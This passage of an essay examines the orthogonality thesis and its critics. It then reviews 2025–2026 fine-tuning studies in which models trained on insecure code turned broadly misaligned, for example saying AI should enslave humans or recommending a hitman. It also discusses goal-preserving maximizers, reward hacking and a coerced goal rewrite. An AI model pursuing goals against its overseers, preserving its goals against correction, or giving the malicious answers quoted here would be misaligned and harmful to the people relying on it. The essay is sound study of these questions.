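Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if read charitably, but that the charitable readings give "intelligence" different meanings. The first premise uses what they call general intelligence, and superintelligence is human intelligence and a lot more of it. Bostrom's book defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". In the second premise, intelligence is instrumental, meaning that the agent finds ways to reach the goal it has been given but doesn't reflect on that goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

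It doesn't help, they add, to say that instrumental intelligence is one part of general intelligence. The thesis would then hold for that part, while the first premise needs the whole. (They don't conclude that AI is safe. They think that instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.)

The argument could be repaired by using one meaning throughout, so Müller and Cannon try both. If "intelligence" means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful to them. Humans reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of a life. A mind that surpassed us in nearly everything should be able to do the same. They see four things that a defender of the thesis might say about intelligent agents:

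- they cannot reflect on their goals;
- they can, but would not;
- they would reflect, but never revise their goals as a result;
- they would revise their goals, but still not act on the revision.

They reject all four because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

The human examples show that a generally intelligent agent *can* revise its goals, but to refute the thesis, a critic needs to show that every such agent would, at least if its goals were bad enough. Many intelligent people keep much the same ambitions all their adult lives. Müller and Cannon also take the thesis to imply that any goal is as good as any other, and that intelligence is unrelated to the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom claims neither. He says which goals an agent could have, without ranking them. Dung's point that an agent could reason well about morality without caring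 about it also applies here.

### The machine that wants to win at Go

The other repair is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon doubt that this kind of intelligence would be dangerous enough. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. In scenarios where a chess computer becomes dangerous, it realizes that it could win more games if it had more electricity or if its opponents were dead. To realize this, it has to step outside the "frame" of chess moves, and Müller and Cannon regard moving between frames as a mark of general intelligence. They argue that a machine that can do this should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

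Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI assume this program could think that it might win by bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they apparently assume it couldn't think that winning by better play is more honorable than bribery, that dominating the world may involve suffering, that it is better to keep a promise than to break it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find the line between these two groups of thoughts arbitrary.

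Häggström replies that calling a thought accessible to a machine can mean either that the machine can consider whether the thought is true or that it can also conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that we can. But greater intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Häggström then suggests that for a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If killing everyone did not change the number of games won, its utility would be zero, so the machine would be right to reject the thought that killing everyone has negative utility.

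Häggström foresees the complaint that this reads subjectivism into the moral words, but he doesn't need to read them that way. One item on Müller and Cannon's list is the thought that stabbing the human would hurt them and should thus be avoided. That stabbing hurts is a fact about human bodies, and any machine that is good at predicting people will know it. The step from that fact to "should be avoided" is the kind Hume complained about. Yet if externalists are right that moral judgments needn't motivate, the machine might accept even that step, in the ordinary moral sense of "should", and stab the human anyway. So there is no need to separate thoughts the machine can have from thoughts it can't, because it can have them all and its goal determines which of them it acts on.

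Müller and Cannon's point about frames is better, but their illustration counts against it. They compare a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who watches the whole battlefield and keeps redefining the problem. The general may even give up a battle to win the war. This certainly takes more intelligence than following orders, but the battle was only a means to winning the war, and the general never asks whether the war is worth winning. She moves between frames to serve a fixed goal, as the chess computer does when it takes electricity into account. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both can enjoy the game, but this adult presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before sitting down to play.

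### Judging a goal by the goal you have

Häggström dismisses two of the four options. He argues that a superintelligence that couldn't reflect on its goals would lack an ability that humans have, so it wouldn't be a superintelligence. He also argues that a machine that claimed to have given up the goal of making paperclips but went on making them would still have that goal, because an AI system's goal is what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal, since this may depend on its design.

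The remaining option is that the agent would reflect on its goal without revising it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips, and it compares how many would be made if it kept its goal and if it switched. Usually, keeping its goal would lead to more paperclips.

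The argument that agents would try to preserve their goals is older than this exchange. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made it in 2008, and Bostrom calls the tendency "goal-content integrity". Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when it holds. They consider an agent that can rewrite its own goal and that chooses whatever promises the highest total

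V = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here u₁ is how good the first day is on a scale from 0 to 1, u₂ is how good the second day is, and so on. The number γ is below 1 and makes later days count for less.

Take a machine that scores 0.5 on each day it makes paperclips and 0 on any other day, with γ = 0.9. If it carries on, its total is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Now it discovers that it could rewrite its goal so that every day scores 1, whatever happens. Suppose that after doing so it would stop making paperclips. What it chooses depends on how it evaluates the future:

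| Agent | Judges future days by | Expects that after rewriting it will | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have on that day | (makes no difference here) | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Carry on making paperclips | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Stop making paperclips | 5 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant one sees no difference and may rewrite it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse, and Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, any changes it makes to itself will be harmless by the standard of its original goal. (It might still tamper with the device that counts its paperclips, which their result doesn't cover.)

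So intelligence alone doesn't preserve an agent's goal. The agent must also foresee what rewriting itself would do and judge the result by its current goal. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, adds that no agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent that would never knowingly change its goal might still change it by mistake. This gives little help to a critic of the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis requires only some agents of the realistic kind. The agents that fail to keep their goals don't become kinder either. The hedonistic agent, for example, gives up paperclips for whatever goal is easiest to satisfy.

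In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig challenges the usual view that an AI system couldn't rationally change its final goal. He argues that a system that came to have a general understanding of the world and itself might well do so. He means that this is possible in principle. Bostrom could agree, because one possible machine may change its goal while another keeps it. Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence so rigid that it couldn't rethink what counts as a paperclip, but isn't convinced that this difficulty proves anything.

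### Why humans change their minds

Humans seem to change their final goals, so Häggström has to explain why a maximizer would be different. He suggests that we may change goals because we are unsure what we want and so try one aim in life after another, whereas a maximizer has no such confusion about its goal. He thinks one of the nearest human equivalents to a maximizer is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

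The heroin addict is an odd comparison for a defender of the maximizer's intelligence, because many addicts wish they didn't want heroin. But the comparison suggests a better explanation than confusion. The addict also cares about his mother, and that gives him a reason to condemn the craving. Müller and Cannon themselves observe that we often reflect on our goals when two of them conflict. A mind with many final goals can judge each of them by the others, so it can revise quite a lot without relying on a standard outside everything it cares about. A mind that wants only paperclips has no other final goal by which to judge that one.

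Bostrom discusses a harder case, in which someone who doesn't currently like children decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake. This person seems to knowingly adopt a new final goal. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or want the experience of being a parent, which involves that change. This explanation fits some parents but probably not all, and people's goals are less orderly than those of the agents in Everitt and colleagues' proof.

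### Whether giving up a goal is a mistake

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons its goal makes no mistake about means. For example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and on the second day leaves the wall half done. On the first day she was painting, as her goal required, and on the second she no longer had the goal. So there seems to be no moment at which she failed to take the means to an end she had.

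In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that there is such a moment. When Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she presses it. The objection seems right if wanting a blue wall means wanting it to end up blue. It is less clear if she only wants to do whatever serves the goals she has at the time.

Much of this dispute is about what it means to have a goal. Southan and his co-authors don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals, and Southan acknowledged in the discussion that a superintelligence might keep its goals for other reasons. A machine that judges the whole future by its present goal will press the button, whether or not philosophers would call it irrational to leave the button alone.

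### The machine that accepts a bribe

Even a realistic agent would sometimes give up its goal. Häggström imagines a still more powerful AI that kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and can read its program. The kidnapper wants to preserve ecosystems and orders the maximizer to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximizer works out which answer leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. (Häggström notes that this apparently wouldn't work on an agent that followed functional decision theory, which its inventors designed partly to make agents immune to such blackmail.)

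The machine in Miller and colleagues' story changes its final goals to reassure others. Bostrom lists other reasons for an agent to change its final goals. It might already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or storing some part of its goal might take more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth. These cases are exceptions to the rule that agents keep their goals, but in all of them the agent still judges the change by the goals it had beforehand.

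The critic should challenge that second rule. Häggström assumes that a reflecting machine has no standard to use except its present goal. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, a sufficiently intelligent machine would find an objective standard and have to follow it, and he admits that most of his reasoning would then fail. He concedes this circularity in his answer to Lindenfors.

Müller and Cannon's argument has a similar gap, since they assume that a machine reflecting on its goals would find a standard that motivated it. They do consider a machine that sees that its goals are wrong but lacks the motivation to change them. They conclude that anyone who relies on such a machine in an argument has discarded the orthogonality thesis, which is odd because the machine would be a clear example of what is possible if the thesis is true.

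### What a definition can settle

The paperclip maximizer is the same machine whether or not we define intelligence to include judging goals well. If we adopt the critics' definition, which does include it, the maximizer isn't intelligent, but it can still predict what we will do, design better factories than ours and stop us from switching it off. We would need another name for this ability, perhaps "cunning", and Bostrom could restate his thesis as the claim that more or less any level of cunning can go with more or less any final goal. *Architectural Wisdom* instead uses "intelligence" for pursuing a goal and "wisdom" for questioning it.

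This reply also partly answers the charge of equivocation. The case for worrying about AI can use "cunning" in both premises, and it will be valid as long as enough cunning would put a machine beyond our control. Häggström argues this way, and he sees no need for a second kind of intelligence because he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal.

Bostrom's thesis isn't true by definition, because a definition can leave out something that the thing itself requires. We can define a good driver as someone who reliably gets a car to its destination without hitting anything. The definition doesn't mention eyesight, but for most of the history of the car nobody could be a good driver without it. Similarly, Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't mention caring about people, but it might be impossible to become very good at prediction and planning without caring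 about them. Railton's suggestion about moral learning is a claim of this sort, and Bostrom can't refute it by pointing to his definition.

How much the choice of definition settles depends on what we put into it:

| "Intelligence" means | What the definition settles | What remains to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at prediction and planning | Nothing about goals | Whether that skill requires certain goals |
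| The same skill, plus the ability to reason about goals | Nothing about which goals the agent ends up with | Whether reasoning about goals must change them |
| The same skill, plus having goals worth having | The thesis is false, if some goals aren't worth having | Whether a machine without such goals could be just as powerful |

Someone who prefers the third definition to the first disagrees with Bostrom about what the word "intelligence" means. Müller and Cannon's general intelligence is closest to the second definition, and their disagreement with him is only partly about the word. They suspect that no kind of intelligence is both general enough to threaten humanity and narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection. But a dangerous machine could reflect on ethics as well as any philosopher and keep its goal, provided that its conclusions didn't change what it acted to achieve. Agreeing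 on a definition of intelligence wouldn't settle whether a very capable mind could work like that.

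## Whether knowledge and goals come apart in real learning systems

Some critics argue, based on how minds learn, that a very capable mind couldn't keep its goals separate from its knowledge. Their argument doesn't require moral realism or internalism, but they do have to distinguish "impossible" from "unlikely". If highly intelligent paperclip maximizers are possible but would almost never result from the ways people actually build AI systems, Bostrom's thesis is true but much less worrying.

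### Knowing what to ignore

Francis Heylighen begins his objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* with an animal that spits out a berry because it tastes bitter. Its sense of taste substitutes for natural selection by leading it to reject the berry before being poisoned. Heylighen thinks animals have many such substitutes, and that these guide attention as well as action. For example, animals notice dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the background.

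He thinks an intelligent machine needs something similar because of the frame problem, which is that no agent can examine everything that might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to write a 500-word answer. An agent that first built a neutral picture of the world and then checked every possible plan against its goal would never act. So it needs values to determine what is relevant.

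Chess programs don't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either. A program can play practice games scored only by who won and learn from them which positions deserve attention. In Heylighen's broad sense of "value", it has learned to value a safe king, but only because a safe king helps it win. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn to notice cheap wire and ignore sunsets. The frame problem shows that an agent needs some way to tell what is relevant, and almost any goal can provide one.

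Heylighen would answer that chess is a closed world. He imagines a maximizer trying to remove every obstacle to its plans, including rust, termites, nesting birds and sunspots. Each obstacle has many remedies, and the remedies can interfere with one another. Metal beams, for example, keep out termites but can rust. Nobody could remove every obstacle, but people run factories anyway, and a maximizer needs only to plan better than they do. The difficulty also doesn't depend on the machine's goal, since a machine devoted to protecting people would face the same obstacles.

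Heylighen's account of evolution offers support to both sides. Animals' tastes and fears exist because they aided survival and reproduction, so a process with one simple standard can produce a flexible mind. But the animal itself wants sweet things rather than reproductive success in the abstract. A machine trained to make paperclips might similarly end up wanting a mix of things that accompanied paperclips during training. Its mind would be messier than that of Bostrom's maximizer but not obviously kinder, since evolution also produced predators such as sharks.

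Heylighen calls the separation of intelligence from values "highly unrealistic", which is a claim about likelihood. He also calls the search for the best plan physically uncomputable. That would rule out a perfect maximizer in our universe, but not an agent that settles for very good plans. It also wouldn't affect whether the separation is logically possible, which AIXI is enough to show.

Heylighen makes a separate argument about language models, which learn by predicting how a text continues. Given "Killing innocent people is", a model will hardly ever continue with "OK", because the people who wrote its training texts disapproved of killing. He infers that such a model absorbs values along with knowledge. He thinks there is zero probability that it would propose human flesh as a raw material if someone asked it to design a very efficient paperclip factory.

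Even if language models learn facts and values together, it may be possible to change the values afterwards without much loss of knowledge. Similarly, someone who learns French from a monarchist may pick up royalist opinions along with the grammar, and can later drop the opinions and keep the grammar. Researchers have tested whether this kind of separation is possible in language models.

### Bodies that suit some goals

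In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, Bennett (2025) offers what he calls a refutation. He starts from the fact that AIXI depends on the universal Turing machine (an idealized computer) that interprets its programs. He regards this machine as a kind of body, and argues that every agent's intelligence depends on its body in this way and that every body favors some goals over others. He concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent.

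This seems to establish that a single body can't pursue every goal equally well. But the orthogonality thesis lets the designer choose a body to suit the goal, and Bennett holds that "every policy can be optimal if we choose the right body". That seems to support Bostrom more than refute him. In an earlier abstract, Bennett described his target as the "strong" orthogonality thesis, which fits his argument better because he gives a reason to doubt that all pairings of intelligence and goals are equally easy, but not that they are all possible.

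The forum post *Orthogonality is expensive* makes the related point that full generality requires prohibitive resources, so real designs give up some of it for efficiency. This may well be a good forecast, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't require a single fully general machine, because it allows a different machine for each goal.

### Learning in company

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Railton suggests that moral and general learning depend on each other, partly because of how communities learn. He acknowledges that some manipulative people are intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. But he replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one, and that building one is closer to what AI researchers want to do. In his imagined example, self-driving cars that share what they learn on the road learn to drive safely much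 sooner than cars that each keep their data to gain an advantage.

He also describes how children learn. Infants have to predict the people around them, and they get better at this as they stop treating other minds as copies of their own. They watch how adults treat third parties and use this to decide whom to imitate. By three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harmful. They seem to learn about the world and about fairness together, using much the same methods.

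The cars show that inquirers benefit from cooperating with one another. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximizer would also share their data, since they would all have the same goal. They might be an excellent community of inquirers without being useful to anyone else. They would also have a reason to cooperate with people, but only while people had something to teach them.

Railton's comparison with translation also supports the view that knowledge and goals can separate. He thinks a machine could translate "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" well without feeling nostalgia. He adds that a machine could model other people's inner states without reliving them, and could give their goals weight of their own when it decides what to do. But giving those goals weight is a further step, since a machine that can translate a nostalgic line without feeling nostalgia can presumably also predict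 a person's grief without pitying them.

Railton doesn't deny that a designer could produce the model without the weight, so his claim is about what is likely.

### Neither independent nor fixed to each other

Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), rejects two extremes. One is that all minds converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent, which she calls the Diagonality Thesis. The other is Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which pursuing an odd goal adds no difficulty beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. She takes the strong form to imply, roughly, that

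length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

where each length is that of the shortest program that would do the job. Taylor expects this to fail because some goals can reuse parts of the mind's machinery. If a mind already does a lot of algebra, a goal stated in algebra takes less extra code.

One of her arguments is that we can't always distinguish an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose a paperclip factory can store its wire indoors or outdoors. If it stores the wire indoors, it makes 6 boxes of paperclips whatever the weather. If it stores the wire outdoors, it makes 10 boxes if it stays dry and none if it rains. One agent thinks the chance of rain is 1/2 and values every box equally. Another thinks the chance is 2/3 but values a box half as much if it rains.

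| | Chance of rain | Value of a box if it rains | Expected value indoors | Expected value outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Second agent | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 3⅓ |

Both agents store the wire indoors. The second agent's expected values are always two thirds of the first's, so they will make the same choice in every case of this kind. Taylor reasons that intelligence surely affects beliefs, and that if an agent's behavior can't be used to tell its beliefs from its values, intelligence probably affects its values too.

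She calls this one of her weaker arguments, and it is even weaker for agents that learn. If the second agent learned from weather records that it rains half the time, it would value storing the wire indoors at 4.5 and outdoors at 5. It would then move the wire outside, making its unusual values visible to everyone. The ambiguity lasts only where no evidence could correct the belief.

Taylor relies more on the fact that real agents have limited computing power. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started. More intelligent agents tend to notice such problems and make their preferences more consistent, so she expects values to change with intelligence, and she doubts that a mind with wildly inconsistent values could be very intelligent. She comes close to denying that some pairings of intelligence and goals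 are possible. But those pairings involve inconsistent goals, and wanting as many paperclips as possible is a consistent goal.

Taylor's model of a limited reasoner is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on what will be proved. Its probabilities for statements that nobody can prove or disprove keep changing to fit its other probabilities, but they don't have to end up at any particular value. Taylor suspects that reflective agents' values would also change without all converging on the same ones.

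Goals also depend on how an agent describes the world. Paperclips are not among the basic entities of physics, so a mind that thinks in terms of fields and particles has to work out which arrangements of them count as paperclips. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for this, and thinks that paperclips seem most natural to minds of about human intelligence. The difficulty is real, but people still wanted chairs after they learned that chairs are mostly empty space. A maximizer that was unsure about a few borderline cases could still make a vast number of objects that are clearly paperclips.

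Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, though she admits it is unclear what the number measures. She also denies that her view implies that superintelligence is safe or that moral realism is true. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these questions, commented that if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which we should want, giving them the right ones matters as much as ever.

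### Training by reward

Dung gives a positive argument that intelligence and goals are separate in much of today's AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. The designer chooses the rule that assigns rewards, such as the score in a video game, and systems have become excellent at maximizing reward under very different rules, even bad ones. Game-playing systems, for example, often become very skilled at some trick for collecting points, such as moving in circles forever.

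A system that almost never receives a reward will learn little, so the reward rule can't make success too rare. Dung also leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks whatever reward it was trained on, and whether the argument applies to systems trained in other ways. Some philosophers doubt that a system trained only to imitate examples has goals at all.

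The argument also treats the reward as the system's goal, and the two can differ. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may come to love the person who gives it the biscuits. Similarly, a trained system may pursue something that only coincided with reward during training, which makes it harder for developers to choose the system's goals. This doesn't suggest that skill brings good goals, though, because the system can pursue the wrong thing just as skillfully.

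The more serious gap is that today's most general systems didn't learn from rewards alone. Language models first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and reward training came later, so results from a game-playing program can't show whether Heylighen is right about them. Testing that requires taking a model that already knows a great deal and trying to change its values.

### The model that learned to write bad code

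Researchers first did this by accident. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

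After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave disturbing answers that had nothing to do with code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband. On eight selected questions, it gave answers like these 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50 percent with GPT-4.1, a later model.

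The eight questions make the effect look larger than it generally is. The rate was 6 percent on another 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out.

In the control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but didn't become broadly malicious. So the insecure code had this effect only when it looked like something a malicious or careless assistant would write.

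Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code misaligned even a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had never had the final training meant to make a model behave well. This suggests that the insecure code does more than undo that training. This version apparently became more misaligned than the one with the final training, though the researchers had to phrase their questions as programming tasks, which made some answers hard to classify.

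These results pose a difficulty for Heylighen's argument. All of these models had learned human values from human writing, yet a few thousand examples were enough to make some of them recommend murder. Human writing also includes many villains, and a model that predicts text well must be able to predict what they say.

### What moved and what stayed

A model that gives bad answers might just have become less capable, so Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured ability separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen sets of examples, such as insecure code and bad financial advice, and compared each model before and after on eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and abuse. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training. For twelve of the thirteen sets, they also trained models on the same prompts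 with good answers, and those models hardly changed.

Their measure of change is

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 60 percent of its answers before training and 80 percent afterwards, the rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the shift is 0.5. The researchers measured ability with science questions, arithmetic problems and tests of following instructions.

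| Model | Average shift towards bad behavior | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
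| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

In most of these models, behavior got clearly worse while ability stayed about the same. Ministral lost some ability, which may account for part of its large shift in behavior. Several models also gave more rambling answers, and the researchers scored behavior only on the coherent ones. The last model barely changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual design untouched.

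So values can change while knowledge stays the same, which is roughly what the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. But the values didn't change one at a time. Some of the insecure-code models discriminated more often, though nobody had trained them to. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules, hoping to find one that taught the narrow task without changing the model's other values, but none clearly did better.

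One explanation is that fine-tuning on bad answers leads a model to imitate, in every context, the sort of character who would give them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports something like this. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that existed in the model before fine-tuning. The researchers prevented broad misalignment by blocking this pattern during fine-tuning, and produced it by adding the pattern to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned.

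If this is right, a model's values are tied much more closely to one another than to its knowledge. A model that loses its kindness may also lose its honesty but still be able to do arithmetic. The orthogonality thesis is about whether goals depend on intelligence, so it can be true even if goals are tied to one another.

The bundles of traits limit what these experiments can show. Betley and colleagues describe the misaligned behavior as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so the models are more like bad-tempered people than paperclip maximizers. If a model trained on human writing could take on only characters found in that writing, it might never pursue an alien goal, but that limit would come from this particular way of making minds. Traits within a bundle can also vary separately. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same score on the usual eight questions,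 and in 68 percent of those pairs the models differed considerably in at least one kind of bad behavior.

The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this depended largely on the lengths of the answers in the training data. When researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. This is evidence against a lasting change of character, but it hardly challenges the separation of values from knowledge.

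### Whether abler models behave better

The fine-tuning experiments show that someone can make a knowledgeable model behave badly. Developers normally try to make models behave well, so we also want to know whether their models behave better as they become more capable.

Larger language models make moral judgments somewhat closer to ours. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the distance between a model's judgments and human preferences is roughly proportional to the model's size to the power −0.10. For a model ten times larger, that distance is about 21 percent smaller. This improvement is slow, and it is in judging cases, which an expert could also get better at without being motivated to act on those judgments.

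Standing by a judgment under pressure is closer to conduct than making one. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models on factual and moral questions, then nudged them towards wrong answers. The models abandoned 31.8 percent of their correct factual answers and 37.1 percent of their correct moral ones. More capable models abandoned fewer correct factual answers, with a correlation of −0.78 between capability and giving way, but capability made no difference on the moral questions.

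We learn less from how models explain their judgments. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorts explanations by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from self-interest to universal principles. Most adults are in the middle stages, but language models of every size give explanations that fit the highest ones, which suggests that they have learned what admirable reasoning sounds like. Heylighen takes such high scores as good news, but if small models get them too, greater intelligence can't be the cause.

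*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten leading models professed in a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The correlation was only 0.32, but it was not much higher in humans, at 0.41, so the mismatch isn't unique to machines. The ten models made almost identical choices, whether they came from American or Chinese companies. This may be because they learned from similar texts and had similar training afterwards, since the fine-tuning experiments suggest that training matters a great deal. A critic of the orthogonality thesis might instead see the agreement as intelligent minds converging on the same values.

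The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are harder to corrupt. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in stronger models and hardly any in weak ones. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with model size, and the two newest models in their study changed least.

### The practical version of the thesis

All of this concerns what we should expect from the machines people build, but Bostrom's thesis is about something else. The thesis's name makes the two easy to confuse. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* looked at two discussions on a statistics website and found that "orthogonal" meant "not correlated" in the most popular answers. With that meaning, the thesis would become Miles's stronger claim that we can learn nothing about goals from intelligence.

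In his March 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson rejects what he calls the practically relevant version of the orthogonality thesis and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks this would be "a nontrivial achievement", and that when intelligence and goals are so unrelated, somebody has usually put effort into "prying them apart".

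His main reason is that education has helped people get what they want and, he thinks, has also improved what they want. He gives it some of the credit for the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. If knowledge didn't tend to improve goals, we should prefer that anyone who doesn't share our values stay ignorant.

A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* replies that knowledge helps people achieve the goals they have, and that most people already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. On this view, a slave's memoir teaches readers who already cared about suffering how much slaves suffer. This probably explains a lot of moral progress, though perhaps not all of it. It also means that education's effect on people's morals is poor evidence of how knowledge would affect a machine that never cared about suffering.

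Language models are a better test of Aaronson's view than paperclip maximizers, because they learn from the same books we do. He suggested that future systems might have several goals, changeable goals, or goals that depend on how you describe the system, and this describes current models quite well. They mostly behave decently, as he would expect, although their makers train them to. But he also expected that separating intelligence from good goals would normally take some effort, and Betley and colleagues partly separated them without trying to, by training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code.
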